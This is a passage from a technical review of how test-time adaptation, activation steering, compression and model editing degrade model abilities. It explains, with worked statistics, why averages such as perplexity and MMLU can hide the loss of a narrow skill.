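|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics recomputed | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
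| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

EATA without its penalty scored higher than EATA with it on the shorter stream, but scored only 1.1% on the medium stream, which is longer. CoTTA also seemed to work on the shorter stream, but ended below the unadapted network on all the longer ones. EATA with the penalty remained effective on ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, however, it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

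Resetting works well because adaptation is fast and decay is slow. Without the penalty, EATA's update reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so the model soon regains the accuracy it loses in a reset. Resetting does not always help, though. On the hard stream, RDumb lowered a Swin transformer's accuracy from 9.3% to 8.0%. The growth in the network's weights could not serve as a warning because it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed.

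*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten adaptation methods, and identified three general problems. Settings such as the learning rate are hard to choose, because each batch's result depends on the batches before it. How much a method helps depends heavily on the network it starts from. Even with the best settings, no method handled every common type of shift. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) studied the first problem by choosing settings without test labels. The only method that tolerated imperfect choices returns to the original network at every step.

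### Collapse depends on the stream and on its definition

The evidence that collapse is inevitable is weaker on easier data. Press and colleagues found that TENT did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images, and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse of TENT or EATA on the same data at the stream length it tested. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 corruptions 100 times and found that CoTTA, even with a very slow-moving teacher, eventually did worse than a more rigid version of the method. Stability on one stream is therefore weak evidence of stability on a longer or harder one.

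Researchers also define collapse differently. Press and colleagues say a network has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, say it has collapsed when its chance of predicting some classes falls to zero even though those classes still occur. This second definition is closer to the loss of a narrow capability. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that never predicts 20 of them loses at most two points of overall accuracy, and adaptation often gains more than that on the other classes.

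### Feedback through running statistics

Recomputing statistics from each batch carries nothing over from earlier batches, which explains the identical scores in fog after ten rounds. A moving average over recent batches does carry errors forward, but they fade as long as the average depends only on the incoming images. If the network's predictions decide which statistics to update, they create a feedback loop in which wrong predictions can distort the statistics used for later ones.

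Hoang and colleagues analyse such a loop in a classifier that stores a running mean for each of two classes. Each new input updates the mean of whichever class the classifier assigns it to. Let D be the distance between the true class means, d the distance from the running mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, and ε the share of inputs labelled 0 that belong to class 1. If the mislabelled inputs are a random sample of class 1, the inputs labelled 0 have an average that lies (1 − ε)D from the true mean of class 1. The running mean moves towards that average, so it drifts towards class 1 whenever:

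ε > 1 − d/D

Suppose class 0 has a true mean of −2 and class 1 a true mean of +2, each with standard deviation 1. If 10% of the inputs labelled 0 belong to class 1, the running mean of class 0 drifts from −2 to −1.6. The midpoint between the two running means moves from 0 to 0.2, and the share of class 1 that falls on the wrong side rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. This increase is much smaller than the 10% error that caused it, so the drift stops. A full collapse requires the error rate ε to keep rising, for example because difficult or one-sided batches keep arriving. The theorem assumes this rise and describes what would follow from it.

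Errors do build up in practice. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, an existing method that combines running statistics with a teacher and student, through the CIFAR-10 corruptions 20 times. It did well for the first few rounds, but then its error rate rose above that of the unadapted network. Because RoTTA also trains weights, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the statistics.

Protecting against label shift can create this kind of loop. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate running statistics for each class and averages them, so that a common class cannot dominate. Because it has no labels, it sorts images by the network's own predictions, and a wrong prediction adds an image's statistics to the wrong class.

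### Adaptation under time limits

Most of these experiments pause the stream while the network adapts, but a camera keeps sending images. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) found that most methods did worse when images arrived at a fixed rate, because slow methods had time to adapt on fewer of them.

In *Tempora*, Sreeram and colleagues extended this to deadlines and delays measured in milliseconds. One of their scores multiplies the share of batches the network answers by its accuracy on those batches. If a network scores 18% without adaptation but answers only half the batches when it adapts, it needs 36% accuracy on that half to break even. CMF, the method that won most often without time limits, lost 211 of 240 timed tests.

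*Tempora*'s main benchmark treats each corruption separately, so it does not measure how errors build up across a long stream. Its third scenario is still relevant, because a method adapts until it has used up a fixed time budget and the network then runs without further updates. Stopping the updates prevents new damage but keeps any damage already done.

### What carries over in a language model

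A fixed steering vector, transport map or cap changes neither the model's weights nor its own statistics. It works the same way in every conversation, so the kind of decline seen with TENT cannot occur, and resetting the model would have no effect.

A language model that trains during use can decline in that way, but much depends on what it trains on. If it learns from its own answers, as in TENT, its mistakes become training targets. If it learns to predict text that users wrote, the targets come from that text rather than from its own predictions, but it could still forget other abilities as it adapts. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) treats error accumulation and forgetting as separate problems for this reason, and uses a different remedy for each.

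A safety method could also keep the weights fixed but update its estimate of the current mean from recent traffic. If that traffic includes the model's replies, the correction changes the replies, which change the estimate and therefore the next correction. Using only users' messages weakens this feedback loop but doesn't quite remove it, because users respond to what the model wrote.

### How a fixed correction can compound

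Even a correction that never changes can do increasing damage within one answer, because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it. If the correction leads the model to write a wrong digit in the third line of a calculation, every later line builds on that digit. Later tokens also depend on the activations of earlier ones, which the correction alters even when it doesn't change the text.

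Suppose the correction gives each token a 0.1% chance of introducing an error from which the rest of the answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens escapes is 0.999ⁿ:

| Length of answer | Share of answers unharmed |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.9% |
| 100 tokens | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 61% |
| 2,000 tokens | 14% |

In a conversation, the length of every reply counts toward the total, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. Ten replies of 200 tokens carry the same risk as one reply of 2,000 tokens.

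The assumption that the model never recovers is pessimistic. If the model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token and a 1% chance of repairing an existing one, the share of answers with an unrepaired error levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however long the answers get. The damage should therefore grow most in tasks where one wrong step ruins the rest, such as proofs and programs, and least in casual conversation.

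Corrections at several layers can compound too. Suppose a channel averages 5 on toxic text and 2 on harmless text at three successive layers, and each layer passes the value on unchanged. A designer who measures the difference in the unaltered model will subtract 3 at every layer, which takes the channel from 5 to 2, then −1, then −4. Linear-AcT avoids this by fitting its layers in order, so the second and third corrections are zero. A cap limits the build-up in a similar way, because once one layer has raised the component to the threshold, the next has less to add.

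Vianna and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on unbalanced batches fell as they matched statistics in more of its layers. Steering every layer of DeepSeek-7B made it incoherent. Neither result shows how the damage grows with the length of an answer.

A short multiple-choice test cannot measure that growth. In the usual form of MMLU, the model receives a fixed question and chooses one letter, so its output never becomes input. If that letter carries the same 0.1% risk, the correction spoils about 14 of the 14,042 answers, compared with 39% of answers that are 500 tokens long. Perplexity on Wikipedia has the same limitation, because each next input token comes from the article, whatever the model predicted. Both metrics can still detect corrections that compound across layers, as they did for DeepSeek-7B.

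The toxicity experiments with Linear-AcT and LinEAS relied on these two metrics, so they do not show whether long answers suffered. The mathematics and instruction-following tests of activation capping are better evidence because the model has to write out its answers. But those answers are usually far shorter than those of models trained for extended reasoning.

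## Why can perplexity and MMLU stay level while a skill is lost?

Perplexity and MMLU cannot show how damage grows over a long answer, and they can also miss damage in the very texts and questions they cover. Both are averages. If an ability k makes up a share wₖ of a test and performance on it changes by Δₖ, the average changes by:

change in average = Σ wₖΔₖ

This sum stays close to zero if the damaged ability accounts for only a small part of the test, if gains elsewhere offset the loss, or if the test does not require the ability at all.

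### A large loss in a small share of the test

Suppose an intervention raises the loss, −ln p, by 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on 0.5% of the tokens in a test text. That is severe, because a correct token that had a 50% probability now has about 7%. But the average loss rises by only 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats, so a perplexity of 8.00 would rise to just 8.00 × e^0.01 = 8.08.

Published figures have the same ambiguity. Under Linear-AcT, Llama3-8B's perplexity rises from 9.06 to 9.56, which adds 0.054 nats to the average loss. The loss could have risen by 0.054 nats on every token, which no user would notice, or by 2 nats on 2.7% of the tokens while staying the same on the rest.

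The arithmetic for MMLU is similar. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam, set a minimum of 100 test questions per subject. It counts 14,079 test questions in all, but AIMS's *MMLU*, a Stanford page of question-by-question results, lists the 14,042 that evaluations score. If a model loses 30 percentage points in a 100-question subject, it gets 30 more questions wrong, and its overall accuracy falls by 30/14,042, or 0.21 percentage points.

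| Loss | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 points in one 100-question subject | 0.21 points |
| From 70% to guessing in that subject | 0.32 points |
| 30 points in each of five such subjects | 1.07 points |
| 2 points in every subject | 2.00 points |

At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the overall score is √(0.7 × 0.3/14,042), or 0.39 points. This is how much the score would typically vary with a different random draw of questions. If two models were tested on separate random draws, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.55 points, so only the last loss in the table would stand out clearly. A model could lose all its ability in a 100-question subject without a visible change in its overall score.

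The same model's MMLU score falls by 0.8 points under Linear-AcT, a net loss of about 112 correct answers. That could be two in every subject or 37 in each of three subjects.

### Comparing the same answers one by one

The loss is still easy to find in the individual answers with a paired test, which compares the two versions of a model question by question. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. If the intervention did no net harm, each changed answer was equally likely to go either way, so the probability of a result at least this bad is the probability of b or more heads in b + c fair coin tosses. This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for checking compressed models.

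If only the answers to the 30 lost questions change, b is 30 and c is 0. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion times, even though the total score moved by about half a standard error.

Real interventions also change many other answers in both directions. Suppose 10% of all answers change at random, half of them for the better. Over the whole exam, b is 732 and c is 702, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. But within the damaged subject, b is 35 and c is 5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 1.4 million, or one in 25,000 after correcting for the 57 subjects that could have shown such a loss.

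An ordinary MMLU run already produces the per-subject scores needed to catch this loss, but reporting only the total leaves them out. A smaller loss is harder to find even with the right test, because 100 questions are too few to distinguish a ten-point drop in one of the 57 subjects from random variation.

Kübler and colleagues found a case where testing benchmarks separately gave a significant result but testing the pooled score did not. They compared a ready-made version of Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 8 bits, with the original on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. In a paired test on the pooled questions, the overall drop of 0.11 points was not significant (p = 0.21), but a test for the largest drop on any one benchmark was (p = 0.014). They ran three such tests on each of ten versions of this model, so a single result at that level could be luck. Pairing also made their overall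 comparison more sensitive, and it detected a drop of 0.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended reporting question-level differences between models, with standard errors. The AcT and LinEAS studies described earlier give overall scores.

### Gains that offset losses

An intervention can improve one ability while it damages another. If the correct token's log-probability falls by 2 nats at 0.5% of positions, and the correct token becomes 1% more probable at all the remaining positions, a perplexity of 8.00 stays at 8.00. Matching activations to a reference taken from everyday prose could plausibly have this effect, by making such prose slightly easier to predict and chess notation much harder.

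Individual answers do change in both directions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of quantising language models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

This balance is surprising because when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute it to the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers. In the largest Llama 2 chat model, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 on questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small. One 4-bit version of the model changed 13.2%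 of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

This also means that a flip often does not indicate a lost skill. Many flips occur on questions where the model was close to undecided, and some happen without any intervention. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unaltered Llama model, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the software or hardware raised the share to as much as 2.8%, with no significant change in accuracy. Two compressed versions of the same model had nearly equal shares of flips, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had become measurably worse, by 0.8 points. The total number of flips measures how much a model has changed, but judging whether it has got worse requires comparing b with c.

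Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning. Their evidence that the changes matter comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks with free-form answers, which GPT-4 grades out of ten. All six compressed versions of the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the original. One version included a book from 1954 when asked to restrict a list to books published after 1980. However, two compressed versions of a smaller Llama 2 model scored about 0.3 points above the original, which suggests the grades are noisy.

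They also argue that losses and gains cancel in perplexity. In their plots, compression looked like symmetric noise added to the log-probability of each token, and symmetric noise leaves the mean unchanged. This slightly overstates the problem, because a model rescales its scores so that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and after that rescaling, independent random noise in the scores raises the average loss. Perplexity responds to heavy noise, but it still cannot distinguish a small loss everywhere from a large loss in one place and a gain in another.

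Opposite changes can cancel out between meaningful groups as well as between random questions. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often compressed models prefer gender stereotypes. In one 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rose by about 6 points for the male group and fell by about 4 points for the female group, so the overall score hardly moved. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) likewise warns that aggregate safety scores can hide different effects on different social groups and dialects. These studies measured bias, not ability, but an average can hide the loss of a skill in the same way.

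### Skills that the test leaves out

MMLU requires only a one-letter answer, and Wikipedia perplexity measures how well a model predicts encyclopaedia prose. Neither tests whether the model can write a working program, fill in a form for other software to read, or hold a conversation in Welsh. These skills don't count towards either score, so adding more questions of the same kind or using a paired test would not reveal their loss.

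A model may answer a question without using the skill the question seems to need. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) checked whether each model's written reasoning supported its final answer when the model's key-value cache was compressed. This cache stores results that let a model refer back to earlier tokens. Of the forms of compression discussed here, compressing the cache is the closest to statistic matching, because it changes what the model has computed during use and leaves the weights alone.

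On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, a compression method called LagKV kept accuracy level or slightly improved it, but the model's reasoning often no longer justified the option it chose. The uncompressed model can also often pick the right option without a sound argument. On tasks without this shortcut, accuracy collapsed once compression removed the necessary information. Level accuracy is therefore weak evidence that compression did no damage, though a drop is good evidence that it did.

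### Which abilities fail first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that a model's abilities do not all decline together. An average can therefore hide the loss of one skill. They damaged eight open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were practical compression methods: Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune a model by removing the weights that seem to matter least, and GPTQ, which quantises it.

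The models answered questions from 16 tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities, science and parts of MMLU. Each task came in four formats: multiple choice, the bare answer, the answer in JSON (a structured format that programs can read) and the answer written twice.

Wang and Bagci first corrected each score for guessing, then described its decline with two numbers:

(a − κ)/(a₀ − κ) ≈ exp(−n·h)

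Here a is the accuracy after damage, a₀ the accuracy before it, and κ the accuracy from guessing. The left side is the share of the original ability that remains. The number h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format.

Under random damage, median fragility relative to multiple choice was 1.5 times as high for bare answers, 2.5 times for JSON, and 8 times for answers written twice. The table applies these ratios to a model whose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 68%. The last column gives the ratio when any response containing the right answer, in any form, counts as correct.

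| Answer format | Fragility relative to multiple choice | Ability left after the two-point fall | Relative fragility if only content counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among options | 1 | 96% | 1 |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 93% | 1.45 |
| JSON | 2.5 | 89% | 1.64 |
| Answer written twice | 8 | 70% | 1.93 |

Most of the extra fragility of the last two formats comes from broken templates. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the repeated format violated the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer present it in the required form. A person could still find the answer in such a response, but a program that expects valid JSON would fail.

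It is less certain that choosing an answer is more robust than writing a bare one. When Wang and Bagci set the guessing rate to zero for every written answer, multiple choice was more robust in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven they had required in advance. The repeated format is the most fragile, for reasons that remain unexplained.

MMLU's usual format is the most robust of the four, so it is a poor early warning for the other three. An ability tended to fail early if the undamaged model gave the right answer only slightly more probability than the most likely wrong one. Arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add. Abilities failed in a similar order under different kinds of damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 between two random kinds in the same model and 0.875 between compression and random damage.

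Within a task, the model lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and looked only at questions the undamaged model had answered correctly. For capital cities, they counted how often the country and its capital appear together. The correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for a set of science questions. These are moderate correlations from two tasks. In a control task where the model looked up codes given in the prompt, which requires no memory of facts, the correlation was 0.08. Frequency mattered less than format. The most common quarter of answers kept 17 points more of their accuracy than the rarest quarter, while multiple choice kept 42 points more than the repeated format.

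Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They divided the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, by the popularity of each question's subject. Compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Wang and Bagci reply that the answer's popularity matters, rather than the subject's. In their data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted whether a fact survived when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency had no consistent effect of its own.

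Their other explanation is that Wu and colleagues included facts the original model did not know. That cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Wu and colleagues also looked at facts the original model had answered correctly. After one mild form of compression, the model lost 19% of those about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second benchmark. It is still unsettled which facts are most at risk, but at mild settings, where standard metrics suggested little damage, 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers became wrong.

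Wang and Bagci also measured the error that comes from assuming every ability loses the same share. They estimated the strength of each compression from four tasks, then predicted accuracy on the other twelve. Under that assumption, the typical error was 20 to 21 percentage points. When they instead used each ability's fragility under random damage, the error was 11 to 12 points, about as much as two runs of the same random damage differ.

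Perplexity was a much worse predictor. Wang and Bagci fitted the relationship between the rise in loss on a fixed text and the loss of correct content in seven models, then applied it to the eighth. The predictions had an R² of −0.88, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same rise in perplexity could accompany a small loss of correct content in one model and a large loss in another.

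Under GPTQ, the tasks failed in much the same order as under random damage to the same model, but the order hardly agreed from one model to the next (median correlation 0.095). The shared order also did not extend reliably to long answers. In tests of step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and calling external functions, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position in the order under noise and pruning. Mathematics became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models tested. We therefore cannot tell which long tasks are safe from a list of fragile short-answer skills.

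### Damage that averages misjudge after pruning

Researchers noticed uneven losses in image classifiers several years earlier. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning. On ImageNet, removing half the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. About 50 classes would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, so chance explains some of the 170 but not all. The classes that did worse than average lost more than the others gained.

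The images whose usual predicted label changed after pruning were mostly unusual or difficult. The unpruned network classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Many required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. Reviewers judged that a fifth of these images had wrong or inadequate labels, so part of the apparent loss was on images with no clearly right answer.

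Perplexity can also rank damaged versions of a language model in the wrong order. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and tested it on sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then have John give a drink to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the 26 attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) mainly responsible for choosing the right name. The unpruned model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 11.5 on simple stories.

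| Version of GPT-2 small | Perplexity | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of neurons removed, chosen by size of weights | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of attention heads removed at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 70% of attention heads removed, chosen by size of weights | 83.8 | 47.9% |

The model with 30% of its neurons removed looks the least damaged by perplexity of the three pruned models in the table, but it was the worst of all twelve at choosing the right name. It was correct 17.7% of the time. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. All 26 heads were still in place, but the information reaching them had changed. One head that normally copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence now attended mostly to "John".

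The explanation for this change is doubtful, because the paper attributes it to removing the largest neurons, while its method removes those with the smallest weights. The result also comes from a very small model and artificial sentences. More importantly, perplexity had already risen more than sixfold, so anyone checking it would have known that the model was badly damaged. The study shows that perplexity can misrank damaged models, but not that a model can lose a skill while perplexity stays level.

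### When an average does give warning

The best evidence that perplexity can reveal lost skills comes from model editing. Editing changes a few weights to replace a single fact, such as the city where a university is based, and is meant to leave everything else alone. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that one edit could ruin a model. After the worst edit they found for Llama2-7b, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 78.5% to 50.9%, close to guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 0.1%.

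The team then edited each of three models to 23 levels of perplexity, up to about 50,000, and compared perplexity with performance on up to six benchmarks. Higher perplexity went with lower scores in all three models. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences was enough to find the disastrous edits, so it could detect them with far less computation than running every benchmark after every edit. Low perplexity was also often a sign that performance had been preserved. After 107 ordinary edits with a method called ROME, perplexity was 37.5, and all six scores were within 1.5 points of the original.

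In one case from the same experiments, perplexity and a multiple-choice score understated the damage. After 107 ordinary edits with another method, MEMIT, perplexity rose to 99.8 and PIQA accuracy fell to 70.7%. Allowing for guessing, the model kept 73% of its ability on PIQA. On Natural Questions, which requires a written answer to a factual question, the score fell from 18.6% to 1.2%, so only 6% of the ability remained. This fits Wang and Bagci's finding that models tend to lose the ability to produce an answer before they lose the ability to choose one. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for detecting drastic changes but warn against using it for fine comparisons.

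Earlier studies of editing may have missed the collapses because they tested only samples of edits, or averaged the results over so many edited models that a few collapsed ones barely affected the mean. A steering method could have the same problem if researchers averaged its side effects over many target behaviours.

An average best detects damage that is widespread and mostly in one direction. If the log-probability of every token falls by 0.1 nats, perplexity rises from 8.00 to 8.84. Damage to a common ability also raises perplexity noticeably. If program code makes up a tenth of the test text and the log-probability of each code token falls by 2 nats, perplexity rises from 8.00 to 9.77. The incoherent DeepSeek-7B and the misplaced honesty threshold in Llama, both described earlier, were widespread failures of this kind. A bad result on perplexity or MMLU is a good reason to reject an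 intervention, but a good result is a weaker reason to accept one.

### Compression as a guide to statistic matching

These cases prove that a model's average score can stay acceptable while the model becomes much worse at a particular skill, but they do not show how often statistic matching causes such a loss. Apart from the study of key-value caches, the evidence comes mainly from changes to weights. Pruning and quantisation disturb many weights throughout a network, largely regardless of what any direction in the activations represents. A safety method that matches statistics at inference time leaves the weights unchanged and moves activations in directions that its designers chose.

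Wang and Bagci explain the order in which abilities fail by the size of the disturbance relative to the model's margin, so roughly random damage overturns narrowly held answers first. A fixed steering vector pushes every input the same way, which could change that order. It could spare a skill with narrow margins that does not use that direction and ruin one with wide margins that depends on it. Rare facts and JSON output may therefore not be the first to fail.

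Other parts of the evidence apply more directly to statistic matching. An average can stay level after a skill is lost, whatever caused the loss. The failure in GPT-2 also resembles what statistic matching could do, because the heads that copied names were intact but failed when their inputs changed.

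## What do wider tests find after interventions on language models?

Several studies from 2026 change a language model's activations while it runs, as statistic matching does, and test the model on more than perplexity and MMLU. Most add or subtract a vector, which can match a mean but does not change the spread. Some of the changes they found are lost abilities, while others are changes in style or willingness to answer, which matter to users but do not remove the underlying skill.

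### Twenty-three methods compared with a prompt

The widest comparison is SteerScope, a test suite from Yang and colleagues' *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They steered two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, towards 500 concepts. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one that included the concept and one that avoided it, and most of the steering methods learned from these pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept, how well they addressed the instruction and how fluent they were.

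Relevance and fluency are two of the suite's eleven side-effect metrics. The other nine cover knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, simple mathematics, instruction following, common misconceptions, two kinds of social bias, resistance to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. SteerScope expresses each loss as a fraction of the metric's range:

loss = (score before − score after)/range

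The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

Yang and colleagues compared every method with simple prompting, which puts a short instruction about the concept before the user's request. No activation method got more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without a larger composite side effect. One of the strongest, A-PSR, trains a vector for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods, stronger steering meant larger side effects.

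Weighting eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so the team drew a million random sets of weights. Prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of the draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, that figure dropped to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. An activation method can therefore do better than prompting for someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

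The composite is an average, so it can hide a large loss on one or two metrics. SteerScope also averages each score over many steering targets. If one of 500 vectors cut MMLU accuracy from 60% to 25%, the average would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

### Difference in means, metric by metric

DiffMean, the suite's version of difference-in-means steering, adds one vector at layer 20. Of the 23 methods, it is among the closest to matching a mean. However, its reference is text about a concept instead of safe text. Yang and colleagues also chose the strength that gave the best results, which may not make the two means equal.

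The table shows average changes for 50 concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Model and method | Language | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, DiffMean | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2B, DiffMean | Others | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2B, prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
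| 2B, prompting | Others | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 9B, DiffMean | English | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 9B, DiffMean | Others | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 9B, prompting | English | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9B, prompting | Others | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In English, the 2B model lost 0.84 points of relevance for each point of concept expression with DiffMean, and 0.12 with prompting. In the other languages, concept expression with DiffMean was just as strong, but the losses of relevance and fluency were more than twice as large. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect on this model to compare, 11 lost more relevance outside English and 9 lost more fluency.

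Yoo and colleagues tested an English threshold in other languages but did not measure whether the answers got worse. Yang and colleagues found that answers did get worse with DiffMean, although it is a different method and they tested it on different models.

Some of the drop in relevance comes from a change of style that the task requires. The methods had to bring in a concept even where it did not belong, and an answer that digresses to mention it will score lower. A drop in fluency is a better sign of lost ability, since prompting inserted more of the concept with almost no loss of fluency. The grades are only moderately reliable. In an earlier check of the same grading prompts, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.58 with those of human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

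DiffMean also did poorly with few examples on the 2B model. When Yang and colleagues estimated the vector from 24 answers per concept instead of 144, it raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by only 0.03. Drawing a different 24 answers typically changed that gain by 0.04. On the 9B model, a vector estimated from 24 answers raised the score by 0.21.

The paper plots DiffMean's results on MMLU, mathematics and the other benchmarks as curves without listing the scores. It concludes that training-free methods such as DiffMean usually have worse side effects for a given gain than methods that train their interventions.

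### Losing the ability to ignore irrelevant text

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a clearer case of a narrow loss while benchmark scores stayed level. They tried to correct a common fault in question answering, in which a model answers from what it learned in training instead of from the document it is given. For example, a model may have learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship, but the supplied document has been altered to name Duke. The steering was meant to make the model answer "Duke".

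Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The difference-in-means version contrasted examples that gave the document's answer with examples that gave the original answer. It added the resulting vector at one layer and one token position, which is a lighter intervention than most statistic matching. The calibration set held 256 examples. They included some questions without a document, paired with the original answer, to protect the model's memory for facts.

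The wider tests covered MMLU, school mathematics (GSM8k), the same questions with no document, and the same questions with a distractor. A distractor is a passage on a related topic that does not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. The table shows accuracy before and after difference-in-means steering.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
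| Follows the altered document | 35% → 52% | 55% → 80% | 52% → 62% | 55% → 69% |
| MMLU | 55% → 62% | 62% → 60% | 49% → 44% | 29% → 24% |
| GSM8k | 45% → 45% | 19% → 21% | 31% → 30% | 0% → 0% |
| Question alone | 49% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 32% → 27% | 18% → 20% |
| Question with a distractor | 46% → 25% | 25% → 4% | 22% → 4% | 14% → 1% |

When a question came with a distractor, a passage that does not answer it, three of the four models almost stopped giving the right answer. Accuracy on this test fell by 10 to 25 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. The models could still answer most of the same questions without a passage, so they still knew the facts. They had lost the ability to recognise that a passage does not answer the question. This matters in practice because search tools that feed documents to language models often return irrelevant ones.

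The lost ability is closely related to the intended change. Steering a model to trust documents more will predictably make it trust the wrong ones more, so the result does not show that steering can destroy an unrelated skill such as chess or organic chemistry. The benchmark checks could not have ruled that out either. Each used only 500 questions, which for MMLU is about nine per subject, so even a five-point drop in the total score could be due to chance. Gemma scored 0% on GSM8k before steering, mainly because it did not follow the required answer format, so that test could not have shown a loss.

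In other cases, the standard tests did reveal the damage. One of the other methods trains a vector to make the desired answers more probable. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut MMLU accuracy from 55% to 28%, close to chance, and GSM8k accuracy from 45% to 28%. But accuracy on factual questions asked without a document rose from 49% to 52%, so someone who tested the model only on those questions would have concluded that its knowledge was intact.

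### When multiple choice and written answers disagree

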